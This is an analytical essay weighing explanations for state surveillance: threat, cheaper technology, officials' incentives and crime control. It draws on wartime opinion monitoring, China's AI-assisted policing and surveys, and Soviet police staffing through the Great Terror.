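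When Holquist compared Bolshevik surveillance in 1920 with tsarist surveillance in 1915, much of the contrast disappeared. By 1915 the tsar's army was opening soldiers' mail on a huge scale. One summary from 1916 classified 30.25 per cent of letters as patriotic, 2.15 per cent as depressed and 67.6 per cent as indifferent. In October 1915 the interior minister ordered provincial officials to report every month on the mood of workers, peasants, teachers and students. Many of the officials were baffled and kept reporting that nothing had changed until the revolution of February 1917.

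The Bolsheviks' enemies in the civil war monitored opinion too. The anti-Soviet government of the Don territory, in southern Russia, founded an information agency in May 1918, before the Soviets began their own regular reports. The agency sent out agents disguised as actors, refugees and obstetricians. In one report, it complained that some men were answering the call-up unwillingly, although only two or three per cent had dodged it.

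The democracies did the same. The French army set up postal boards to read and analyse letters, and by 1917 its general staff was compiling regular bulletins on morale. Britain's postal censorship staff grew from 170 at the end of 1914 to 4,861 in November 1918. That is about half the Soviet figure for 1920, but Soviet Russia had far more than twice Britain's population, so Britain had more censors per head. In the United States, the forerunner of the FBI monitored socialists, pacifists and German Americans, according to History News Network's *China's Rising Surveillance Capacity Ill Omen for Other Modern States, Too*.

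Holquist argues that these governments shared a new idea of ruling: older states wanted obedience, but these treated their population's beliefs as a resource to measure and improve. He calls the tracking of individual troublemakers *policing* and reserves *surveillance* for reporting on the whole population in order to change it, though both are surveillance in ordinary usage. The category "indifferent" supports his argument, because indifferent people do not usually start revolutions. He also cites the reading huts, village cabins stocked with newspapers and pamphlets, which both sides in the civil war used to educate peasants politically.

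Some of Holquist's evidence is less convincing. By one report, nearly 8 per cent of the prisoners in Soviet labour camps belonged to an informer network in 1944. Holquist says these informers can't have been there to protect the state, since it had already locked up its enemies, and must have been part of the effort to re-educate them. But prisoners can still escape or riot, so camp commanders had good reason to want informers who could warn them.

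### A common cause, or a common danger?

The wartime programmes suggest that Bolshevik ideology was not necessary for mass monitoring of opinion, but they are less clear about the cause. All these governments were fighting a war they might lose, and the Soviet government of 1920 was fighting for its existence. The dates fit the threat explanation fairly well. France expanded its monitoring in 1917, when its commanders had become deeply worried about morale. Holquist himself links Britain's late start to its late introduction of conscription, because morale matters more in an army of citizens.

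He replies that the war gave states an opportunity to do what they already had in mind. Local councils in the Russian province of Ufa were planning a network of reading huts before the war began. Monitoring also continued after the war. British intelligence officers wrote weekly summaries of opinion until early 1920, and the Soviets went on reading the mail throughout the 1920s.

Both points have some force, but neither rules out threat as a cause. Holquist attributes the persistence of surveillance partly to governments' preparations for the next war, which were also a response to danger. The most reasonable reading is that modern ideas about managing populations made mass monitoring conceivable, and war then gave governments an urgent reason to do it. The British case also complicates the claim that surveillance reveals weakness, because a government can read millions of letters out of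 fear of defeat abroad without being close to losing power at home.

Ideology mattered more in how the Soviets used the same tools. They relied on Marxism to decide whom to help, whom to attack and roughly how long the transformation should take. Holquist's best example is the grain campaign of 1920–21. The White governments had also tried to manage the food supply, but the Bolsheviks assumed that determined people could meet any target. When drought kept farmers from delivering their grain, officials treated the shortage as evidence of hostile intent, brought the farmers before revolutionary tribunals and often had them shot.

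### Making people countable

The political scientist James C. Scott offered a broader explanation that applies to almost any state. A government finds it hard to tax, conscript or vaccinate people when it does not know who they are, where they live or what they own. It therefore reduces them to standard entries such as surnames, addresses, occupations and plots of land. Scott called the result *legibility*, meaning that officials can understand the society without leaving their desks. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) summarises his warning that when the desire for legibility joins "high modernism", a confidence that experts can redesign society by plan, the state imposes its simplified picture on people whose lives don't fit it.

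Legibility adds a necessary step to Arendt's account. A government can't deport everyone in a category until somebody has recorded who belongs to it, and those records may come from officials with harmless purposes.

Anastasopoulos and Lian give an example from China. During the Covid pandemic, the authorities gave each person a health code, typically green, yellow or red, that determined where that person could go. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest. Fear of unrest explains this abuse, but not why the authorities introduced the codes.

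Legibility is too general to explain authoritarian surveillance, though. Democracies also run censuses and issue identity numbers. The concept helps explain why states of all kinds learn more about their citizens over the centuries, but not why a secret police force would double in size in a particular decade. It also overlaps with the public-order explanation wherever the state wants the information to deliver services.

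### When belief decides whom to fear

Fear and ideology can drive surveillance together, because ideology shapes what rulers fear. Governments with different ideologies may see the same strike as a pay dispute or as an attack by a class enemy. Macmillan's *The Search for Enemies*, a textbook account of Stalin's and Mao's rule, describes how Marxist thinking turned real conflicts into a hunt for "class enemies", who came to include senior communists. In an earlier case, History News Network describes the French revolutionaries of the 1790s as afraid of losing the republic to foreign monarchies and internal dissent, and as believing completely in a programme of radical equality.

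The illustrative model from the previous section can show how the two motives combine. There, a ruler paid $c$ for each unit of surveillance $s$, faced a threat $\theta$, and stood to lose $L$ if he fell. Suppose he also values each unit at $v$ for its own sake, because it helps him remake society. He now minimises

$$(c-v)\,s+\frac{L\,\theta}{1+s},$$

and as long as $v$ is smaller than $c$, his best choice is

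$$s^*=\sqrt{\frac{L\theta}{c-v}}-1,$$

or zero if $L\theta$ is smaller than $c-v$.

With $c=1$, $L=100$ and $\theta=0.04$, a ruler with no such beliefs chooses $s^*=1$, while a believer with $v=0.75$ chooses $s^*=3$. If the threat falls to $\theta=0.01$, the first ruler stops watching people and the believer drops to $s^*=1$. Both respond to danger, but the believer watches more at both levels of threat. If $v$ is larger than $c$, the ruler watches as many people as he can, whatever the threat. Arendt makes a stronger claim, that opposition hinders surveillance. In the model, $c$ would then fall when opponents disappear, so surveillance can rise as the threat declines.

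An explanation that combines fear with the wish to remake society is more plausible than either alone, but it can become impossible to refute, because any odd choice of target can count as an ideological fear. The two motives should still have different effects after a regime has clearly defeated its opponents. If fear drives surveillance, it should level off or slowly shrink, though agencies defending their budgets may delay this. If rulers want to remake society, surveillance should continue or grow until they give up the project. Historians can check this against the staff records of the Soviet and Nazi police.

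Comparing equally threatened regimes would also help. If ideology matters independently of fear, a totalitarian ruler should collect information about people who could not threaten him, such as elderly churchgoers or citizens bored by politics, while Wintrobe's tin-pot dictator would not bother. How officials act on the information is better evidence than the files themselves, since a frightened ruler may also want reports on the public mood. Lectures, re-education and compulsory changes in daily life, which have accompanied monitoring in Xinjiang, suggest an aim beyond preventing revolt, though a government may also re-educate people because it believes this will prevent one.

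Records of what leaders said in private are the most direct evidence for or against Arendt's version of the argument. She was right if they joked about the conspiracy among themselves and enlarged the police anyway. If they spoke of it in private as they did in public, they were probably afraid of it, and ideology had shaped their fear.

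## The case that cheaper tools, officials' interests and ordinary policing drive surveillance

A ruler who feels safe and has no wish to change how people think or live may still end up with a large surveillance system. Equipment gets cheaper, police chiefs ask for more of it, and nearly everyone wants fewer burglaries. Any of these can lead a government to watch more people, even in a year when nothing has alarmed it.

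### Watching gets cheaper

A large secret police force is expensive. Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020), in *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, put the Stasi at one spy for every 66 East Germans, counting regular informers as well as staff. A dictator who wanted to copy it had to recruit, train and equip thousands of people and keep them loyal, and most dictators could not. Digital tools remove much of that obstacle because a government can buy the technology abroad and teach a small group of officials to use it. By 2020, the Chinese company Huawei had supplied surveillance technology to more than a dozen authoritarian regimes, and private Israeli firms had reportedly sold spying software to Angola, Bahrain, Kazakhstan and others.

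The same three political scientists put the argument more strongly in *The Digital Dictators* (2020), published in *Foreign Affairs*. They argue that software can monitor more people than human watchers can, and that "no one has to pay a software program" to read text messages. That understates the cost, since governments still have to pay for servers and for people to check the alerts. According to *The AI-Surveillance Symbiosis in China*, a summary by the think tank CSIS of research by the economists Noam Yuchtman and David Yang, Chinese local governments that buy facial recognition after unrest also put more police in desk jobs, probably to run it. Still, the cost per person watched has surely fallen a lot.

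Falling prices have a less obvious effect on budgets. In the illustrative model of a ruler's choice, where surveillance costs $c$ per unit, the threat is $\theta$ and the ruler would lose $L$ by falling, total spending comes to

$$c\,s^*=\sqrt{cL\theta}-c.$$

The table holds $L\theta$ at 4, so the ruler is never more frightened than before, and lets the price fall.

| Price $c$ | Surveillance $s^*$ | Spending $c\,s^*$ |
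|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.25 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |

When surveillance equipment first gets cheaper, rulers who had bought none start buying it, and spending rises. As prices keep falling, they can buy what they want for less, and spending falls. A surveillance budget can therefore rise for years without rulers becoming more afraid. If it keeps rising long after equipment has become cheap, something else is probably pushing it up, though that could simply be that the state has more money.

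Frantz and colleagues combined country experts' ratings into an index of digital repression and tracked it from 2000. The index rose in both democracies and dictatorships, roughly as we would expect if prices fell worldwide. But it is a crude measure of surveillance, because only one of its six components covers the monitoring of social media. The rest cover censorship, filtering, shutdowns and state-controlled substitutes for social media, and a government needs hardly any technology to switch off the internet.

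Their main example also fits the threat explanation at least as well as an argument about cost. Before Cambodia's election of July 2013, the government kept the opposition out of the traditional media, so the opposition organised online. Thousands protested against the fraudulent result. The government temporarily blocked Facebook in August and shut internet cafés in one province in December. In late 2014 it set up a "Cyber War Team" to look for anti-government activity online, and a year later it passed a law that gave it substantial influence over telecommunications firms. Nothing suggests that these measures became affordable in August 2013. The protests seem to explain their timing, although technology determined which measures were possible.

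Frantz and colleagues compared yearly changes in digital repression with yearly changes in torture and political killings, and found that the two rose together. This result relies heavily on experts' judgements, and an expert who hears about a crackdown may rate a country worse on every measure. If digital tools simply did the old job for less money, we might expect them to replace beatings and torture. Frantz and colleagues argue instead that better information lets a government target its violence more accurately, which makes the violence less politically damaging. Egypt's government, for example, planted software on dissidents' phones and used what it learned to arrest at least 33 opposition figures. Cheap surveillance can therefore make a regime more violent even if its leaders are no more afraid.

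### Officials who need a threat

A security agency that reports no threats risks a smaller budget, so it has a reason to find plots, as the Soviet police did on a large scale. A ruler whom everyone fears has few ways to check what it reports, so he may pay for more surveillance than the real danger requires.

This makes the institutional explanation hard to separate from the threat explanation. The ruler's fear is genuine and the minutes of his meetings will record it, but it may have come from reports that an agency wrote to support a budget request. To find out why leaders felt threatened, historians also need to know what the agency believed when it wrote those reports.

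Officials further down can expand surveillance without deceiving anyone. Wang and Minzner (2015), in *The Rise of the Chinese Security State*, traced the careers of China's national and provincial police chiefs, court presidents and chief prosecutors from 1978 to 2013, along with the heads of the party committees that oversee all three. In the 1980s court presidents and chief prosecutors were as likely as police chiefs to lead the provincial committees. From the early 1990s police chiefs held most of these posts, and court presidents and chief prosecutors almost never did. Police chiefs also gained seats on the provincial standing committee, the party's highest body in each province, until more than half of them had one in 2005. That share later fell below 40 per cent, but largely because police chiefs moved to provincial government posts of equal rank.

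The party also changed how it graded officials. In 1991 the leadership told party leaders at every level to set social-order targets that would affect local officials' pay and promotion. An official who missed these targets could lose the credit for good work in other fields, such as economic growth. Over time, stability maintenance (*weiwen*), the Chinese government's term for preventing and containing protest and disorder, became part of almost every official's job. By 2007 the national committee that coordinated this work had over 40 member organisations, including the tourism agency and the central bank. In 2013 the deputy head of a township in Sichuan resigned, complaining that stability maintenance took four months of his year and left only four for real government work.

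Under these rules, a county official worried about his promotion has good reason to track a farmer who plans to take a complaint about his land to Beijing. Neither the official nor anyone in Beijing needs to believe that the farmer could bring down the party. But from outside, the official's behaviour looks the same as that of a regime afraid for its survival, because both buy surveillance equipment after a protest.

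Wang and Minzner argue that the rules also encouraged the unrest they were meant to prevent. A mass petition could end an official's career, so people with grievances over land, pollution or business disputes learned to threaten to organize one, whether or not they had a good legal case. Officials responded with concessions and with a larger security apparatus, which developed its own interests in money and power. In a cycle like this, the number of protests is partly a product of the security system, so researchers can't treat it as an independent measure of danger.

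Wang and Minzner argue that fear created the system and officials' incentives then helped it grow, so they don't treat the two explanations as rivals. They trace the new rules to the leadership's reaction to the Tiananmen protests and the collapse of communist governments in Eastern Europe. They reject the popular idea that the system was the personal empire of Zhou Yongkang, the security chief from 2007 to 2012, because the shift began more than fifteen years before he took over. A promoted police chief is better placed to win arguments over funding, but their data measure rank, not how much surveillance each chief bought.

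Purchasing records are more direct evidence, and they show that cities and counties buy most of the Chinese government's AI technology. CSIS points out that an agency that does not spend its whole budget may receive less the next year, and that surveillance equipment counts as a responsible way to spend the rest. This could explain a fair number of cameras.

Surveillance suppliers have their own reasons to want the work. Yuchtman, Yang and their colleagues found that a facial-recognition firm gains commercially from a police contract in a city with many cameras, because the contract gives it data that it could hardly get elsewhere. Firms that won such contracts later released, on average, two more commercial software products and three more government ones than firms without a contract. Because firms want the data, they bid lower for these contracts, so a city can get a cheap system. *How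 the CCP Outsources Surveillance* (Ong, 2026) describes an online-monitoring industry worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year, in which private companies search for sensitive posts on behalf of party committees and government agencies.

Firms like these profit from their customers' fears. Ohlberg (2026), in *Outsourcing Influence*, reports that the Chinese company GoLaxy has long catered to the party's anxieties about public opinion and was already selling a product for monitoring it in 2009. Firms may exaggerate a danger to make a sale, and sales records won't show whether they did. But GoLaxy's pitch depended on the party already being worried about public opinion, so this example fits poorly with an explanation that leaves out fear.

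### The Chinese government's case

The Chinese government explains its surveillance as a way to make people safer. Ji (2026), in *AI-empowered safety*, an article in the state magazine Beijing Review, reports that criminal cases fell by 12.8 per cent in 2025 and names AI as a main driver of the country's growing safety. In the city of Wuxi, police robots warn riders who aren't wearing helmets, and robotic dogs help to dispose of explosives. Nationally, police models search for signs of fraud, such as frequent video calls from unknown accounts, and alert local officers before the victim sends any money. Ji also includes an earthquake warning service with more than 400 million users, which benefits the public but does not involve watching anyone.

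Crime fell further in the first half of 2026. *China sees further gains in public safety as criminal cases fall* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, put criminal cases 16.5 per cent below a year earlier. Theft, robbery and similar crimes fell by 38.9 per cent to 307,000 cases, and homicides reached their lowest level on record. In *公安部：上半年我国刑事案件、治安案件数量分别同比下降16.5%、11.3%，命案发案降至历史最低位*, 张 (2026) reported from the police ministry's press conference that telephone and online fraud fell by 15.6 per cent and that officers visited 2.926 million people to persuade them not to fall for it.

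Fraud is probably the government's best example of a crime that calls for surveillance. The victims are ordinary people, and the police can hardly step in before the money has gone unless they monitor calls or payments. Police research also partly supports the view that ordinary policing drives surveillance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that the AI work of Chinese policing organisations concentrates on recognising faces, gaits and fingerprints and on detecting forgeries, all of which would be useful to police in any country.

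The crime figures are less conclusive than they look. The wording of another Xinhua report, *今年前5个月刑事案件同比下降* (李 and 朱, 2026), shows that they count the cases police opened. Police can reduce that number by preventing crimes or by failing to record them. Surveys in the late 1980s found that many Chinese police with demanding targets for solving cases left crimes out of their reports, according to Wang and Minzner, and in 1991 the party gave local officials an even stronger interest in good figures. Murders are harder to hide than petty thefts, so the record low in homicides is the most convincing sign that China has become safer.

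Crediting AI with the fall in 2025 requires further evidence, because other changes could also explain it. Fewer Chinese people carry cash than ten years ago, the population is ageing, and cameras had been spreading for about two decades before the fall. To isolate the effect of AI, researchers would have to compare cities that adopted it early with similar cities that adopted it late, which they can't do with a national total.

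Even solid proof that cameras reduce crime would not show why the government bought them, since a camera meant for dissidents also films thieves. The official idea of public order is also political. 张 reports that at the July press conference the vice-minister began his list of achievements with campaigns to seek out disputes and deal with petitioners' complaints. The ministry also counted more than 170 cases of online rumours made with AI. Some of those were presumably hoaxes, but a police force that decides what counts as a rumour can also use the charge against critics. So when Chinese officials say surveillance is for public order, they are not denying that they want to prevent protest.

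### How much surveillance do Chinese citizens want?

If people like the cameras, the government may simply be supplying what the public wants. In *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, Chen and Zhan (2025) tested how far this support extends. In March and April 2023 they ran the same online experiment on two commercial panels, with 1,049 respondents from one and 1,084 from the other.

All respondents read a short text about the benefits of digital surveillance, such as catching criminals and tracing infections. One group, chosen at random, read nothing more. A second also read that the state collects and analyses data on citizens' daily activities. A third read instead that the state had used these tools against dissent, for instance by turning health codes against people who wanted to withdraw their bank savings. A fourth read both additions. The researchers based the texts on reports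 in Chinese state media. Respondents then rated four kinds of surveillance from 1 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support).

| Measure | Average support | Fall among those who read both additions |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras in public places | about 3.35 | 4% |
| Cameras in residential areas | about 3.30 | 5.4% |
| Tracking of phone locations | about 2.7 | 11.6% |
| Analysis of phone use | about 2.2 | 12.6% |

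The midpoint of the scale is 2.5. On average, respondents clearly supported street cameras, were lukewarm about location tracking, and opposed the analysis of their messages, searches and purchases. Support for cameras stayed high even among people who had just read about their use against property owners who joined a collective protest.

Public demand could therefore help explain the cameras, but it doesn't explain phone monitoring well. A government that only followed public opinion would have been much more cautious about phones. Chen and Zhan also interviewed police officers in a southern Chinese city in 2022 and found that location tracking had become their favourite surveillance tool because it was convenient and accurate. This doesn't show that fear was the reason for phone monitoring, since a preference for convenient tools is what we would expect if the opportunity explanation were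 right.

The respondents were mostly young internet users, with an average age of about 30. Chen and Zhan acknowledge that older and rural people may know less about digital monitoring and have different opinions.

### Can researchers trust the answers?

Chinese respondents have reason to be careful with strangers who ask about the government. According to China Leadership Monitor, academic surveys of political attitudes have run continuously since the 1980s, although research has become more restricted under Xi Jinping. When researchers ask directly, more than 90 per cent of respondents typically say they support the government. It is hard to know how much of this stated support is preference falsification.

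Researchers can find out with a *list experiment*. They give half the respondents a list of harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half get the same list plus a sensitive statement, such as one expressing support for the party. Nobody reveals an opinion on any one statement, but the difference between the two averages gives the share who agree with the sensitive one. If the first group agrees with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.6, about 60 per cent support the party.

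*Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* reports two such experiments. Support for the party was above 90 per cent when people were asked directly and between 50 and 70 per cent when they were asked through a list. The researchers consider even the list figures an upper bound, because a list may not remove every reason to hide an opinion. Other list experiments give similar or somewhat higher figures. In *Support for government in China*, Hickel takes them as evidence of real popularity, citing estimates of 62 per cent for trust in national leaders, 66 per cent for confidence in the national government and 77 per cent for support of the central government.

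Some scholars doubt that falsification is generally so large. *In Search of Self-Censorship* describes the evidence from authoritarian countries as limited and contradictory. In one Chinese study, answers to sensitive and harmless questions about the regime diverged after a local political purge, as would be expected if people had become more afraid to answer frankly. By contrast, a list experiment in Russia found that Vladimir Putin's approval ratings were largely sincere. It is reasonable to conclude that direct questions in China exaggerate support considerably, but that the party is probably still more popular than unpopular.

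Chen and Zhan asked about surveillance directly, so the average support they found could be too high. They checked for self-censorship by measuring how much more often each person answered "don't know" to sensitive questions than to harmless ones. Adjusting for this hardly changed their results, though it would miss people who lie instead of avoiding the question. The falls in support are more trustworthy, because the difference between the groups is unaffected if everyone overstates their support by the same amount. If reading about repression makes people more cautious, the true falls are larger than the measured ones.

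### Democracies buy cameras too

The United States had an estimated 85 million surveillance cameras by 2021, according to CSIS. That is about one for every four people, compared with one for every six in Chongqing. American city governments do not fear revolution, so cheap equipment and ordinary concern about crime must be enough to produce surveillance on this scale. Many of the American cameras are private, and not all have facial recognition, but the Chongqing total is also a mixture.

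The illustrative model can accommodate such a mayor. Let $K$ be the cost of crime if nobody watches, and suppose that surveillance reduces it in the same way as it reduces the risk of overthrow. The best choice becomes

$$s^*=\sqrt{\frac{L\theta+K}{c}}-1.$$

With $c=1$, an elected mayor who faces no risk of overthrow but has a serious crime problem ($\theta=0$, $K=4$) chooses $s^*=1$. A dictator in a city without crime, with $L\theta=4$ and $K=0$, also chooses $s^*=1$. If the price falls to $c=1/4$, both choose $s^*=3$, so counting cameras would not distinguish the mayor from the dictator.

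The differences lie in how governments use the technology they have. Frantz and colleagues also measured each state's digital capacity, meaning its technical ability to filter or shut down the internet, whether or not it does so. Dictatorships had only slightly more capacity than democracies but used digital repression far more. CSIS refers to strong evidence that some facial-recognition systems in Xinjiang target Uyghurs. Cheaper cameras and ordinary crime don't explain why a government would single out an ethnic minority or stop people with a complaint from boarding a train.

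Fear may not explain all of this difference, however. A dictator has no independent courts, opposition or free press to stop him, so even one who feels secure can use his equipment in ways that would cause a scandal in a democracy. Comparing democracies with dictatorships therefore mixes the effect of fear with the effect of weak restraints. A better test would compare dictatorships with one another, or follow one through calm and anxious years.

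### Timing, spending and targets

The explanations make different predictions about what such comparisons would find.

| Explanation | Timing | Spending | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Growth follows alarming events or warnings | Rises even when prices are steady, and leaders protect it in a slump | The people and places that worry the leadership |
| Opportunity | Growth follows falling prices or rising revenue, in calm regimes as well as troubled ones | Rises, then may fall as equipment gets cheaper, and suffers in a slump | Places that can pay and where installation is easy |
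| Institutional | Growth follows budget cycles, new targets for officials and sales campaigns | Stays high after a danger has passed | Whatever superiors count, such as petitions |
| Public order | Growth follows rises in crime | Follows the cost of crime | High-crime districts, fraud, traffic |

Timing is the easiest of these to measure but often the least decisive. A police surveillance contract signed three months after a protest could reflect leaders' fear, or local officials' desire for promotion under leaders who aren't worried. Looking at who is watched could distinguish the two explanations. Officials concerned about their evaluations would probably focus on whatever counts against them, including harmless petitioners, and neglect threats that don't affect their evaluations. Leaders who fear losing power would probably focus most on people who could organise across cities, even if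 those people have never caused a recorded incident.

If China expands surveillance mainly to fight crime, a record low in homicides and a steep fall in theft should eventually weaken the case for buying more. The police can reply that surveillance keeps crime down, and that fraud has moved online, where they need new tools. Both replies are reasonable for fraud models and cameras outside shops, but they do much less to justify new systems for finding petitioners. If public order is really the motive, purchases of those systems should slow as crime falls.

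## The Soviet Union and Nazi Germany: did secret police grow under threat?

Arendt based her idea of totalitarianism on the Soviet Union and Nazi Germany, but she could make little use of their police records. Historians have since read many of those records, so we can check whether the police grew when rulers felt threatened. This requires distinguishing surveillance from terror, meaning arrests and killings on a scale that destroys or intimidates whole groups. Terror can proceed with very little information. The worst Soviet terror, in 1937 and 1938, began when the political police had less than a third of its 1921 staff.

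### A police force that shrank

The Bolsheviks founded their political police, the Cheka, in December 1917, a few weeks after they seized power. It later became the GPU, then the OGPU, and in 1934 part of the NKVD, the interior ministry. *Les transformations du personnel des organes de sécurité soviétiques, 1922-1953* (Petrov, 2001) takes its staff figures for the political police from the archives.

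| Date | Political police staff | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1921 | 90,000 | Civil war just over |
| November 1923 | 33,152 | Peace and a partial return to markets |
| Mid-1930 | 22,180 | Collectivisation of the farms |
| January 1934 | 25,022 | After the famine |
| March 1937 | about 25,000 | Eve of the Great Terror |
| January 1941 | 46,216 | After the Terror, with war close |

The figures leave out troops and border guards, and the one for 1934 also leaves out clerks.

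The first two rows fit the threat explanation. The Bolsheviks had a huge police force while they were fighting for survival and cut it after they won. They also cut the number of secret agents from 60,000 at the start of 1921 to 12,900 in November 1923. But the new state was very short of money and might have made the same cuts even if its leaders had still felt threatened.

Collectivisation is a harder case. From 1929 the government forced peasants into collective farms and deported those it classed as kulaks. Many peasants fought back. Lynne Viola, in *Peasant Rebels under Stalin* (1996), reports that the OGPU counted 13,754 mass disturbances in 1930 alone. Yet OGPU staff numbers rose by only a few thousand, far less than we would expect if they followed danger. The clearest increase came in 1933, when the OGPU added 4,124 operational staff, mainly to place officers in the stations that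 supplied tractors to collective farms.

The Soviet political police carried out the Great Terror with a small force. By 1937 it had roughly one employee for every 6,500 Soviet citizens, whereas the Stasi had one for every 166 East Germans.

### Sweeps in place of surveillance

Ordinary police were also scarce. *Social disorder, mass repression, and the NKVD during the 1930s* (Shearer, 2001) reports that the Russian republic had about 90,000 regular police in 1930, a quarter of the number in 1913. Fewer than 13,000 of them worked in the countryside. Police in one district near Leningrad had the use of two horses, but only when the local clinic and village council didn't need them. In the Siberian steel town of Novo-Kuznetsk, the force grew from 24 to 38 while the population rose from 28,000 to 170,000. Jails in Novosibirsk had so few guards that prisoners guarded themselves.

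The Soviet government was weak in that it had little idea who was living where over much of its territory, though it was not obviously about to fall. In 1932 it introduced internal passports, which were meant to let the police check daily who had settled in the cities. Local officers lacked the staff to keep the necessary registers, so they continued to sweep through markets, stations and shanty towns and arrest anyone who looked suspicious. Genrikh Yagoda, who ran the police, repeatedly scolded them for it. In the last five months of 1933, special panels in the Russian republic heard the cases of 24,369 people arrested under the passport rules and released nearly 17,000 of them.

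Sweeps became the normal method anyway. In 1935 the police picked up nearly 266,000 "socially harmful elements", a label covering beggars, people without a fixed job and former convicts who still had criminal friends. Panels outside the courts sentenced 119,159 people that year and 141,318 the next. This seems largely to fit the public-order explanation, except that Yagoda regarded disorder as a political danger to the state.

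By March 1936 he was reporting that the problem was largely solved and that nearly every type of serious crime was falling. Shearer gave up his earlier view that the Great Terror was a response to continuing social chaos, partly because he found no sign that leaders in 1937 thought disorder was getting worse.

Yagoda's successor, Nikolai Yezhov, criticized the sweeps. In early 1937 he told the party's Central Committee that 80 per cent of the crimes for which state security had been arresting people had nothing to do with its job. He wanted better surveillance, with informers and patient investigation to catch spies who pretended to be loyal, but five months later he signed the order for the largest sweep.

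### How Order 00447 worked

*The Great Terror*, a chapter in Jansen and Petrov's (2002) biography of Yezhov, reconstructs how Order 00447 came about. On 2 July 1937 the Politburo, the party's top committee, told regional chiefs to register the former kulaks and criminals who had come home after exile or prison. The chiefs had five days to report how many they would shoot and how many they would lock up. Nikita Khrushchev, then the party leader in Moscow, reported 41,305 people, 8,500 of them for shooting. Yezhov summoned police chiefs to the capital, went over the numbers with each one, and issued the order on 30 July.

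The order set quotas for 64 republics and provinces and for the labour camps. The police were to shoot 75,950 people in the first category and send 193,000 in the second to camps or prisons for eight to ten years. A *troika*, usually the regional police chief, the party secretary and the prosecutor, passed sentence after a hurried investigation. Besides kulaks and criminals, the targets included clergy, tsarist officials, veterans of the White armies and members of banned parties.

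The quotas were formally upper limits. The order, translated in Orton's *NKVD Order No. 00447 (English Translation)* (2023), allowed regional chiefs to arrest fewer people than planned but required them to ask Yezhov before arresting more. Yezhov encouraged them to ask. He told the new police chief in Smolensk that it was "better too far than not far enough". Omsk province began with a quota of 1,000 executions, and by 10 December its troika had condemned 11,050 people to death. The operation was planned for four months but lasted until November 1938, by which time the troikas had sentenced 767,397 people, 386,798 of them to death.

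The "national operations" ran alongside it, targeting Poles, Germans, Latvians, Finns and others with links to hostile neighbouring states. These had no quotas. Regional officers bound short summaries of their cases into albums and sent them to Moscow for approval. About three-quarters of the 335,513 people convicted in this way received death sentences. Only a little over a third of those condemned in the German operation were German. The rest included people who had worked for German firms or had been prisoners of war in Germany.

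*Top Down vs. Bottom-up* (Khlevniuk, 2015) gives figures of 1.7 million arrests and 740,000 death sentences from October 1936 to November 1938. That is nearly 70 arrests for each member of the political police, although ordinary policemen also took part.

The NKVD took its first names from surveillance card files it had spent years building on people with suspect pasts, and the original quotas were based on those files. As Moscow raised the targets, the files became too slow a source, so officers tortured prisoners until they named their friends and neighbours, asked village councils who had the wrong social origins, and raided markets and building sites. Khlevniuk cites a study of the Tomsk archive that found denunciations in fewer than 0.5 per cent of cases. He also reports that officers stopped working with their own agents because they could invent conspiracies faster than informers could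 find them.

So the Terror drew on surveillance at first and then largely did without it. It also gave the police more people to watch, because the order required them to register and monitor the family of every person they convicted.

The political police nearly doubled in size between 1937 and 1941, and according to Petrov's hiring figures, much of the growth came after the Terror. In 1939, under Yezhov's successor Lavrenty Beria, the NKVD dismissed 7,372 operational officers and hired 14,506. Some of the increase may reflect a broader count, because the 1941 total includes military counter-intelligence, transport police and training schools. The Soviet Union had also just annexed territories with more than 20 million inhabitants. Still, staff numbers are a poor guide to the timing of Soviet repression, because they point to 1939 rather than 1937.

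### Was Stalin weak, frightened or misinformed?

J. Arch Getty, an American historian, thinks the Terror came from an insecure leadership with a weak grip on the provinces. Khlevniuk, a harsh critic, summarises the argument as follows. The 1936 constitution gave the vote back to former kulaks and other "enemies", and Stalin planned elections with more than one candidate to discipline regional party bosses. The bosses feared they would lose, so they made Stalin drop the plan and pressed him to approve mass arrests, which would remove hostile voters.

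If this is right, weakness at the centre caused the killing. Khlevniuk replies that nobody has found evidence that the regional bosses could dictate anything to Stalin, and that their own fate suggests they couldn't. Of 58 regional and republican first secretaries, 24 had lost their posts by the time the operation began, and most of them died soon after. Another 11 lost their posts in July, and almost all the rest did by the end of the year. Getty's main document is a Politburo decision of 28 June to set up a troika in Western Siberia, apparently at the request of the local party chief. But the request followed an instruction of 2 June from Yezhov's deputy, who told the Siberian police to investigate an underground network there.

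Khlevniuk argues that Stalin expected war and wanted to destroy a "fifth column", people who would rise up behind the lines when the enemy attacked. The phrase came from the Spanish Civil War, which Stalin followed closely. In June 1937 he told a meeting of military leaders that the supposed plotters in the Red Army had wanted "to make a second Spain in the USSR". Getty objects that nothing alarming happened abroad in the months around July 1937 and that Order 00447 does not directly mention a foreign threat. The first objection is hard to accept, because Japan attacked China on 7 July and Germany and Japan had signed a pact against international communism the previous November. The second has some merit, because the order's opening paragraphs are about sabotage on farms, railways and building sites. But the documents for the national operations, which began within weeks, refer repeatedly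 to foreign spies.

A June 1937 police report from Western Siberia combined the fear of foreign invasion with the fear of revolt at home. The regional police chief, Sergei Mironov, warned that an underground army would rebel when Japan invaded. Shearer quotes his calculation that 208,400 exiled kulaks were available as the army's "social base". But Khlevniuk says the material was fabricated, and that Mironov produced it because Yezhov had told him the matter was important.

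In *The Great Fear* (2016), James Harris argues from Soviet intelligence files that the leadership developed a grossly exaggerated fear of conspiracy and invasion. According to CRASSH (2017), a Cambridge research centre that hosted a talk on the book, he finds almost no substance in the charges against the victims. An article at History News Network making the same case says that the Bolsheviks spent much of the 1920s and 1930s expecting an attack by non-existent alliances of capitalist states. Stalin also set production targets that no factory could meet and interpreted the resulting breakdowns as sabotage.

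This combines the threat explanation with the institutional one, since Stalin was afraid of plots that his own police had reason to invent. Harrison, an economic historian, treats this as a question about power, because a dictator who cannot stop people lying to him may not be fully in control, however absolute he looks. But Harris's account can make Stalin seem too much like a victim of bad information. Stalin had done a lot to encourage any reports that frightened him, by promoting the men who reported plots and getting rid of Yagoda, who was slow to find them.

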